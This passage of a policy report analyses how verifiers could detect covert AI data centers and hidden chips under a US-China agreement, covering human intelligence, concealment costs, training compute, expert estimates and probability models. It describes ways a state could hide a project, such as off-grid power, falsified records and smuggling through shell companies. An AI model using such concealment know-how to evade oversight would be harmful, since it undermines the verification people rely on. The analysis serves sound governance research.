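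Polygraphs would be of little help. Scher cites a US National Research Council finding that the evidence does not show them to be reliable for screening, though he thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. He also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project or as buyers of chips. These might deter a private company or a rogue researcher, but a state that appoints its own staff and already has the chips would have less reason to respond to strangers.

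States can recruit human sources without the host state's permission. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence as highly feasible within a year, but this rating covers how soon states could use it, not how often it would find a hidden site. The draft treaty says a determined intelligence community can be expected to notice most large efforts involving many researchers and AI chips, but does not test that claim. There is strong evidence that a capable state can counter spying. Between about 2010 and 2012, China reportedly dismantled much of the CIA's network of informants in the country, killing or imprisoning many of them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where CIA officers will operate. It also argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills other channels with disinformation.

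The objection about closed states applies less to foreigners, because a state that can threaten its own electricians has much less control over a foreign supplier's sales staff or a shipping agent in another country. Human sources are therefore likely to be most useful for detecting projects that need imported equipment, and least useful for those that a large country can build entirely by itself.

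People can also be wrong or lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his claims to argue for the 2003 invasion. He later admitted he had made them up. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when a verifier can confirm a report independently. This is much easier when the source names a building than when they say only that a secret project exists, because the verifier can check the building's power supply, look for cooling equipment and ask for an inspection.

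## Estimates of what concealment costs in money, time and computing power

Every precaution against satellites, inspectors and informants makes a covert data center more expensive, slower to build or less productive. No state has published the accounts of a hidden AI site, so any estimate has to start with figures from open sites and adjust them using assumptions about the effects of concealment.

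### Money

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, with $26 million for servers and network equipment and $12 million for the facility (land, building, cooling and power connection). Epoch AI's $9.0 billion figure for Google's Omaha site is this rate multiplied by the site's 237 MW, so it isn't separate evidence of what Google spent. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of $44 million per megawatt looks higher only because it is based on server power alone. IT power is about 1.14 times server power, so the earlier estimate is equivalent to just under $39 million per megawatt of IT power.

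At this rate, an unconcealed 10 MW site costs $380 million, including $120 million for the facility. Concealment mostly affects the facility, so it adds less to the total cost when the facility is a smaller share of it. At Epoch's split, that share is 32 percent, and doubling the facility's cost would bring the site to $500 million. The share is probably smaller in China, where construction costs about $6 million per megawatt, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. If the computing equipment cost the same as in the United States, doubling the facility's cost there would add only 19 percent to the total.

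The table gives estimates of some of the extra costs for a 10 MW site. All are inferred, although the electricity price and average load come from data on unconcealed American sites.

| Extra cost | Estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Digging new halls | $12–36 million | 24,000–72,000 m³ of rock at $500 per m³ |
| A private gas plant | $35 million | 13 MW plus a third in reserve, at $2,000 per kilowatt |
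| Diesel instead of grid power | $19 million a year | Fuel at $1 a litre, grid power at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Less efficient cooling | $1.9 million a year | Facility power of 1.5 times IT power instead of 1.14, at 71% average load |

Digging the halls and building the gas plant would together cost at most $71 million, so doubling the facility's $120 million cost is a fairly generous allowance. Excavation could use up most of the extra $120 million if the rock were difficult, since digging the larger halls at $1,500 per cubic metre would cost $108 million. The cost of diesel would become significant within a few years.

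Electricity is otherwise a small part of the cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* estimates that a 1 GW site would use about $1.3 billion of electricity a year even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than 4 percent of what the site costs to build at Epoch's rate. Undersea construction might cost much more than these options. Teague and colleagues think cable laying, seabed work and crane barges are plausibly the largest extra expense compared with building on land, but they don't estimate their cost.

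Replacing chips early could cost a covert operator more than disguising the site. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including running costs and the purchase cost spread over the life of the equipment. Because buildings outlast chips, each dollar spent on the facility adds about 13 cents to the yearly cost, compared with 24 cents for servers. Doubling the cost of the facility would raise the yearly cost by only about 18 percent, whereas a three-year life for the computing equipment would raise it by 53 percent, to about $13 million per megawatt. A state that could not order spare parts without attracting attention might well have to retire equipment early. However, ChinaTalk assumes a three-year life even for ordinary data centers, in which case open sites would also have the higher yearly cost.

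Rahman (2026) calculates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that splitting a training run of 10²⁵ operations among many small sites, linked by ordinary internet connections, costs about three times as much as doing it in one cluster.

### Building time

Of the open sites available for comparison, Google's in Omaha has the best-documented dates. Workers began clearing the land in November 2021, and the first building was operating by April 2024, about 28 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the third building took 20 months from foundation to operation. Satellite images show when construction started, but Epoch AI partly infers the opening dates. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete. Converting an existing building can be much faster. xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus in the old Memphis factory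 in 122 days.

Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou took 34 months, six months longer than Google's first building and 14 months longer than its third, although the third started on a prepared site. The comparison is weak because the Tencent site is much smaller than either of Google's buildings, and Tencent may not have been in a hurry. Using a closed mine could save most of the digging time.

Keeping spies out also takes time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to protect an American AI project from Chinese espionage and sabotage, argues that a highly secure site needs a new building with the security designed in, and that the infrastructure takes years to obtain. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a co-author's warning that dozens of data center sites could end up "essentially stranded". The study is about protecting a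 site whose existence is known, but a covert project would need similar vetting of suppliers and staff, which makes a quick conversion like Colossus harder to repeat in secret.

In an open race, a delayed site falls far behind. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a site designed to match the record would have only about 30 percent of the record capacity if it opened a year late. Delay would matter less under an agreement, because the other parties would presumably be building more slowly and a violator would need to beat only what the agreement allowed them.

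The value that chips lose in storage is a more certain cost. The servers and network equipment for 10 MW cost $260 million and lose 24 cents per dollar of their value in a year, so a year's delay wastes about $62 million, which is more than digging the halls is likely to cost. The state could avoid this loss by buying its chips later, but by then an agreement might have made new purchases much harder to hide.

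### A year of training on 10,000 chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A training run never reaches this speed because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they average 40 percent of it, the year's total for 10,000 chips is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations

The chip's speed comes from its specifications. The 40 percent is an assumption in line with large open training runs. The total would roughly double with 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use.

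The next table compares this with the training of known models, using the totals that Rahman lists.

| Model | Calculations in training | Source of the figure | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Developer | 10 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI estimate | 2 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Developer | 3.6 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI estimate | 6.3 months |

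A data center near the smallest size that satellites are supposed to detect could repeat GPT-5's training in about half a year. It would pass 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which California's SB 53 starts regulating developers, in under ten months. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer frontier models have probably used more computing. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, and a team without access to GPT-5's methods would need to run its own.

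Breakdowns would reduce the year's total. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 4.7 unexpected interruptions a day. Teague and colleagues say that operators on land can resume training within minutes and complete repairs within hours. A covert site might be slower because the state would keep its crew small to limit possible informants. If each interruption cost an hour of training, the site would lose about a fifth of its working time. If 1 percent of the servers also failed each month and nobody repaired them, the site would lose an average of another 6 percent of its computing capacity over the year.

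These two losses, both assumed for illustration, leave about 9.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, still well above the estimate for GPT-5. If the facility also costs twice as much as an open site, each useful calculation costs about 75 percent more.

The limit on size is a far greater handicap. Google's Omaha site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and could do in 18 days what a hidden site of 10,000 chips could do in a year, even if the hidden site lost no time or computing power. The hidden site could copy an older model fairly quickly, but it would take years to do what a large open site can do in a few months. It would also have less room for mistakes, since a failed run could waste six months.

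### Whether the penalties would deter a state

The costs of concealment could help deter cheating even when detection is uncertain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from Aumann and Lindell's research on computer security, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. Concealment costs reduce that gain, so a lower probability of detection is enough to deter cheating.

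Suppose a state values the model it could train at a 10 MW site at $1 billion, and exposure would cost it $5 billion in sanctions. If the site cost $380 million, the net gain would be $620 million, and a probability of detection above 12 percent should deter the state. If the site cost $500 million instead, that threshold would fall to 10 percent. If the site also did a quarter less computing and the model were worth a quarter less, the threshold would fall to 5 percent. The lost computing therefore affects the decision more than the extra construction cost does, although a model's value may not fall in proportion to its computing.

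By the same rule, the argument fails if the state expects a military advantage worth $20 billion. Its net gain would then be almost four times the cost of exposure, and even certain detection would not deter it. The verifier would need heavier sanctions or a credible way to stop the project before it finished. An extra $120 million is also a small sum for a major military power, far less than the price of one nuclear submarine. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater training makes sense "only where concealment, rather than efficiency, is the objective". But a state breaking an agreement would have that objective, so inefficiency affects its choice of hiding place more than its decision to cheat.

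A shortage of computing power deters concealment more than the expense does. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China, designed by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. It calculates that a state using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better successors) and gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, cheating would bring little reward for years, and the project could be exposed at any time during them. The account isn't independent, because the blog's author wrote some of the plan.

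The median estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. This is a small share of the world's chips, but at the rate used above, they could do about 290 times the computation used to train GPT-5 in a year. Even at the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for the newest Omaha building in mid-2028, they would need nearly 300 MW, or about thirty sites of 10 MW. According to the post, members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

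How much the shortage of chips deters a state depends on its goal. A state trying to overtake rivals that have most of the world's computing power would be at a severe disadvantage, but one that wanted a model able to do a particular military task might need only a fixed amount, however much its rivals had.

Such a state could also wait. Astral Codex Ten warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI that takes a city-sized data center to train today might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. If computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart use, chips five years newer would do about ten times as much work in the same 10 MW. Waiting helps in this way only if the state can get the newer chips. An agreement that tracked every chip from the factory could leave it with only the ageing chips it had hidden at the beginning,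 which would gradually wear out.

Better algorithms would help even old chips, and they are much harder to control. One reader of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that presents the plan, argues that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another points out that the American and Chinese governments could then each run covert projects without the other knowing. The plan tries to prevent this by slowing research on algorithms and letting progress come mainly from additional computing power, which a covert project cannot copy. A reader of the group's other post asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms.

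Whether 10,000 chips are enough for a covert project to find useful algorithmic ideas depends on how much computing those ideas take to develop. If most need only a few chips, 10,000 are more than enough. Another reader of *AI 2040* estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gives no evidence. If that is closer to the truth, a covert project would have trouble finding out which of its ideas work in a large model.

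## Expert estimates and probability models of detection

Penalties deter a state only if the verifier is likely enough to catch it. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, because there is no record of covert sites found or missed. A few researchers have published estimates, but they rarely estimate the same thing. Some estimate how many chips could escape a verifier's count, and others estimate how large a single site could be and still stay hidden. Converting one figure into the other requires guessing how the state would spread its chips, since a million missing chips could fill one large site or a hundred smaller ones.

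### Guesses about chips and sites

Scher, writing for MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape control if the treaty took effect. He shows no calculation and introduces the estimate with "Nobody knows". His range allows for chips hidden before the agreement and gaming chips modified for AI work, though he thinks a verifier would easily notice anyone buying gaming chips on that scale.

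At the rate used for the cost estimates, 10,000 H100s (the low end of his range) would take about six months to repeat GPT-5's training, while 500,000 working together (the high end) would take about four days.

Scher's guess also assumes that inspectors would have a great deal of access. They would audit chip suppliers, put cameras in chip factories and visit data centers, and they would rely on satellites, power analysis and whistleblowers to find undeclared sites. He thinks governments that shared his fear of superintelligence would accept even fairly invasive checks. His estimate therefore concerns how well verification would work if governments agreed to it, and he acknowledges that they would not agree today.

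For training spread over many small sites, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reaches the more confident conclusion that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. Scher reviewed the work and helped direct it, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic, and conclude that a verifier cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They judge that satellites, aircraft and power monitoring each only partly work against a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and don't work at 10,000 or below. Without concealment, they expect satellites and aircraft to work at 10,000.

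They still think a site that large would be hard to hide, and suggest rewarding whistleblowers to help find it. No test like Clymer's classifier test supports their ratings against concealment. They list concealment among the limitations of their analysis and call its effects very uncertain.

Neither Baker and colleagues nor Harack and colleagues estimate the odds of finding hidden sites, though both groups discuss how to search for them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, both groups would use satellites, aircraft, whistleblower protections and human intelligence. Baker's group would also use cyber and signals intelligence, while Harack's would monitor electricity use through a grid comparison. The grid comparison requires more access because the inspected state must describe its power network, whereas intelligence agencies can intercept communications without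 its help.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The most detailed published attempt is the Covert Project Supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can audit. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release in July and described the AI Futures Project as a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the scenario's authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

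The analysis starts with the world's AI computing capacity, which in the scenario is about 200 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2029. It then estimates how much of that capacity China could divert if it began a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would easily find most chips, which are in data centers the size of small cities, and would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

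The supplement estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval, so the supplement puts the chance that the true figure lies outside it at one in five. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, the interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the median of 1.5 million would be 0.75 percent of the total.

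Those figures cover only the diversion of chips and exclude the further chances the United States would have to find the project while it was running. In the scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors and ways to check AI work without revealing its secrets. One member of the team thinks a project of this size would very likely be caught even without those inventions, but is less sure of it.

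The last part of the analysis covers how fast an undetected project could progress. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while declared AI research uses about half of the world's 200 million, or about 200 times as much computing power. This gap is the main reason the group expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, although leaks of better algorithms would speed it up.

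Astral Codex Ten states that the governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. That leaves 1.5 percent hidden, slightly more than the top of the supplement's range, so it is better read as a cautious figure than as the most likely outcome. At the median, the governments would locate about 99.25 percent.

Astral Codex Ten also writes that the United States could be confident of locating at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. That doesn't follow, because the supplement's percentages are shares of the world's computing. If China had a tenth of the world total, the median diversion would be 7.5 percent of China's capacity, leaving 92.5 percent in known sites.

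The figure of 500,000 H100-equivalents is an assumption for one branch, not a forecast. It is a third of the median estimate, so with the same efficient chips the project would need about ten 10 MW sites instead of thirty.

Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about covert projects while writing Plan A, and they think further work could improve this analysis considerably. In a discussion hosted by the group, one member says that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because declared AI would keep improving. If governments dismantled the chip industry instead, the same project might spend years improving its algorithms while no one else made progress. The member says it is not obvious from the group's models which plan would turn out better.

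A reader in that discussion says the analysis may overlook that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. Scher also expects hidden chips to wear out but knows of no good estimate of how long they last. If five years is right, a project that needed more than a decade would have to replace its entire stock about twice. The spares would have to come from the original diversion or from new production, which the agreement would track.

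### Comparing the estimates

| Source and date | Estimate | Method | Assumed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher for MIRI, after the 2025 draft treaty | 10,000–500,000 H100-equivalents escape control | Personal guess | Inspections, supplier audits, cameras in chip factories |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 | Hidden sites of 10,000–100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out | Ratings of each detection method | Varies by method; legal and political obstacles left out |
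| Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 | Largest hidden cluster has at most about a million chips | Production minus chips with traceable owners | Sales and ownership records |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | China diverts 0.1–1.4% of world AI computing; median 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Model and team judgement | Competent US enforcement of the plan |
| Reader replying to the AI Futures Project, 2026 | Over 70% chance that espionage exposes a covert project | Personal judgement | Ordinary spying, in a world that has dismantled its chip industry |
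| MIRI, undated | "Highly unlikely" that distributed training stays secret | Several detection methods combined | Worldwide agreement to pause AI development |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | No number; very secret sites would be hard to find | Review of verification methods | Intelligence, plus protected contact with staff |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | No number; coarse grid data might expose undeclared sites | Review of verification methods | The inspected state's description of its grid |

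The estimates of missing chips are closer than they look because they apply to different dates. The AI Futures Project's median is three times the top of Scher's range, but it is for a world with about ten times today's 20.2 million chips. If the same percentages applied today, and each chip counted as one H100-equivalent, China could divert between 20,000 and 280,000 chips, which is entirely within Scher's range.

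This agreement only weakly supports either estimate. The researchers belong to a small field and borrow from one another, and Koopmanschap and Barten built their framework partly on the draft treaty that Scher helped write. None of them could check an estimate against a real hidden site.

### Combining several chances of detection

A verifier with several weak methods may still have a good chance of finding a site. Suppose satellites have a 30 percent chance of exposing a particular covert data center, power records 20 percent and human sources 20 percent. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, which leaves about a 55 percent chance that at least one finds it.

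The site's chance of staying hidden depends heavily on whether the 55 percent figure applies to one year or to the project's whole life. If the verifier has an independent 55 percent chance of finding the site each year, the site has less than a 2 percent chance of staying hidden for five years. If 55 percent is the total, the site has a 45 percent chance of never being found. At 20 percent a year, it would have a 33 percent chance of staying hidden for five years (0.8⁵) and an 11 percent chance for ten.

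These calculations are too optimistic when one cause can defeat every method. For example, a state might put the site inside a guarded military complex with its own power plant, falsify the records and stop the staff from leaving. Suppose such secrecy has a 50 percent chance of defeating all three methods. To keep the same average chances as before, the methods must succeed 60, 40 and 40 percent of the time when the secrecy fails. At least one of them then finds the site in 86 percent of those cases, or 43 percent overall. In the extreme case, where power records and human sources expose only sites that satellites would have found anyway, the combined chance is 30 percent.

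The dependence can also help the verifier. For example, a site that leaves the grid to escape the power records needs its own power plant, which satellites may detect. If no two methods found the same site, their chances of detection would add up to 70 percent. The same three figures are thus consistent with a combined chance of anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, depending on how the methods' failures are related. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent", but some of those layers check declared computers and can't reveal hidden ones. The layers that can would have to get past the same host government.

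Shared causes have an even larger effect over time. The table compares two cases in which the verifier has a 20 percent chance of finding a site in its first year. In one, every site faces the same 20 percent chance each year. In the other, half of the sites are so well hidden that the verifier never finds them, and the rest face a 40 percent chance each year.

| Years of operation | Chance of still being hidden, equal risk | Chance of still being hidden, half never found |
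|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

The difference matters for Plan A, which relies partly on a covert project needing more than a decade. If every site has the same risk of detection, the verifier would probably find the project in that time. If some sites are practically undetectable, waiting ten years instead of five adds almost nothing to the chance of detection, because within five years the verifier has caught most of the projects it could catch.

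A verifier that finds nothing should become less suspicious, but how much less depends on whether all covert sites are equally likely to be found. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a covert site. After five years without a discovery, that estimate should fall to about 8 percent if every site faces the same risk of detection, but only to 12 percent if half can never be found.

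Clues that share a source can also make a verifier too sure that it has found something. Starting from the same 20 percent suspicion, three independent clues, each three times as likely if the site exists as if it does not, would raise the probability to 87 percent. But if the clues come from three agencies that all relied on the same defector, they count as only one, and the probability should be 43 percent. Curveball's false account of Iraqi weapons laboratories shows how serious that mistake could be. A model would repeat the mistake if it added up sources without accounting for where each got its information.

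### Searching for buildings or tracking chips

Optimists argue that a covert project needs many chips, that each detection method gives the verifier some chance of noticing them, and that the project has to stay secret for years while its chips wear out. The reader who puts the chance of discovery by espionage at over 70 percent also argues that a successful project would become visible when the state tried to use its AI to build robots, drones or more computers. But discovery would then come late, and this sign would be less helpful in a world that already had many robots and data centers to take over.

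Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on new chips to remain effective even under limits too strict for a search to enforce. Their preferred controls would track every chip through manufacturing, testing, packaging and installation, deny transfers outside the monitored system, and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. If this worked, the verifier would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. They add that research should not concentrate on searching just because it is difficult, since progress may be easier on the other two problems, tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones.

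Tracking chips also limits the total amount of hidden computing, however well a state disguises its buildings. If a verifier could reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips from a million to 100,000, no covert project could use more than 100,000, whether at one site or spread across many. Ruling out a 10,000-chip site in the same way would be much harder, because with 20.2 million chips in the world, the count would have to be accurate to about one chip in 2,000.

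Smuggling shows that current tracking falls far short of that standard. A 2025 report by CNAS, an American think tank, describes one smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. Sellers used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. One Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s, which would be enough for the larger of the hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out.

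The smugglers were evading American export controls, however, which China had not promised to help enforce. An agreement that placed inspectors in the factories and required both governments to keep registers would be harder to evade. The sellers also talked to reporters, so the trade was hardly secret. But chips smuggled before an agreement would still be missing from its initial count.

That count is difficult even without smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and estimates the total both by adding up every chip China could have obtained by any means and by working out how much computing its AI companies need to train and run their models. A verifier could compare the two estimates, since chips used for secret training would appear in the supply but not in the demand from known models. Idle and broken chips would also contribute to the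 gap, so it would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating.

Governments can use both approaches, counting chips to learn how many are missing and searching to find where some of them went. The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other states' cooperation, and that the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau keep track of sales of American chips.

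The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the idea of verifying AI by counting and capping it. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons, and that states compete for its inputs, including computing, chip factories and talent. It also thinks China would gain from an agreement that slowed its rivals while it caught up. This objection is more about whether an agreement is worth having than whether a state could cheat, since it would apply even if a verifier could find every hidden site. However, chip tracking does count one of the inputs the institute considers important.

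### Disagreements about facts and about access

Research could settle some of these disputes. Records from operators of large declared clusters would show how long AI chips last. A trial in which one team disguised a data center and another searched for it would give the first real evidence on concealment. Scher discusses a more drastic experiment, in which international authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they thought a cheater might have. This could show how far a covert project might have progressed, but he has mixed feelings about it because the authorities would be deliberately advancing the technology they had banned.

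Other disputes concern what governments would do. Scher expects leaders who feared extinction to spend billions on better verification and to threaten the AI infrastructure of any country that refused inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before the technology does. They also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home.

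Readers of *AI 2040* disagree about whether either government would try to cheat. One thinks that any state frightened enough to sign such an agreement would be too frightened to run a secret project. Another replies that each government could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding the agreed limit, wherever it was set. The first answers that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. The answer determines how suspicious the verifier should be before looking at any evidence, but satellites and chip registers can't provide it.

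Access and detection also affect each other, according to an article in War on the Rocks, which gives the example of a US-China agreement to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Each additional check may expose strategically valuable information, so the inspected state has a reason to limit checks, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Better AI analysis makes violations easier to detect but also lets the verifier infer more about legitimate secrets. Domestic opponents can then use the remaining doubt to demand more checks.

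If that is right, the chances assigned to each method depend partly on negotiation. A state might hand over its power records only if inspectors stopped asking to interview its engineers. In the earlier example, losing either of the 20 percent methods would reduce the combined chance of detection from 55 to 44 percent. Losing both would reduce it to 30 percent, the chance of detection by satellites alone, which need no one's permission.
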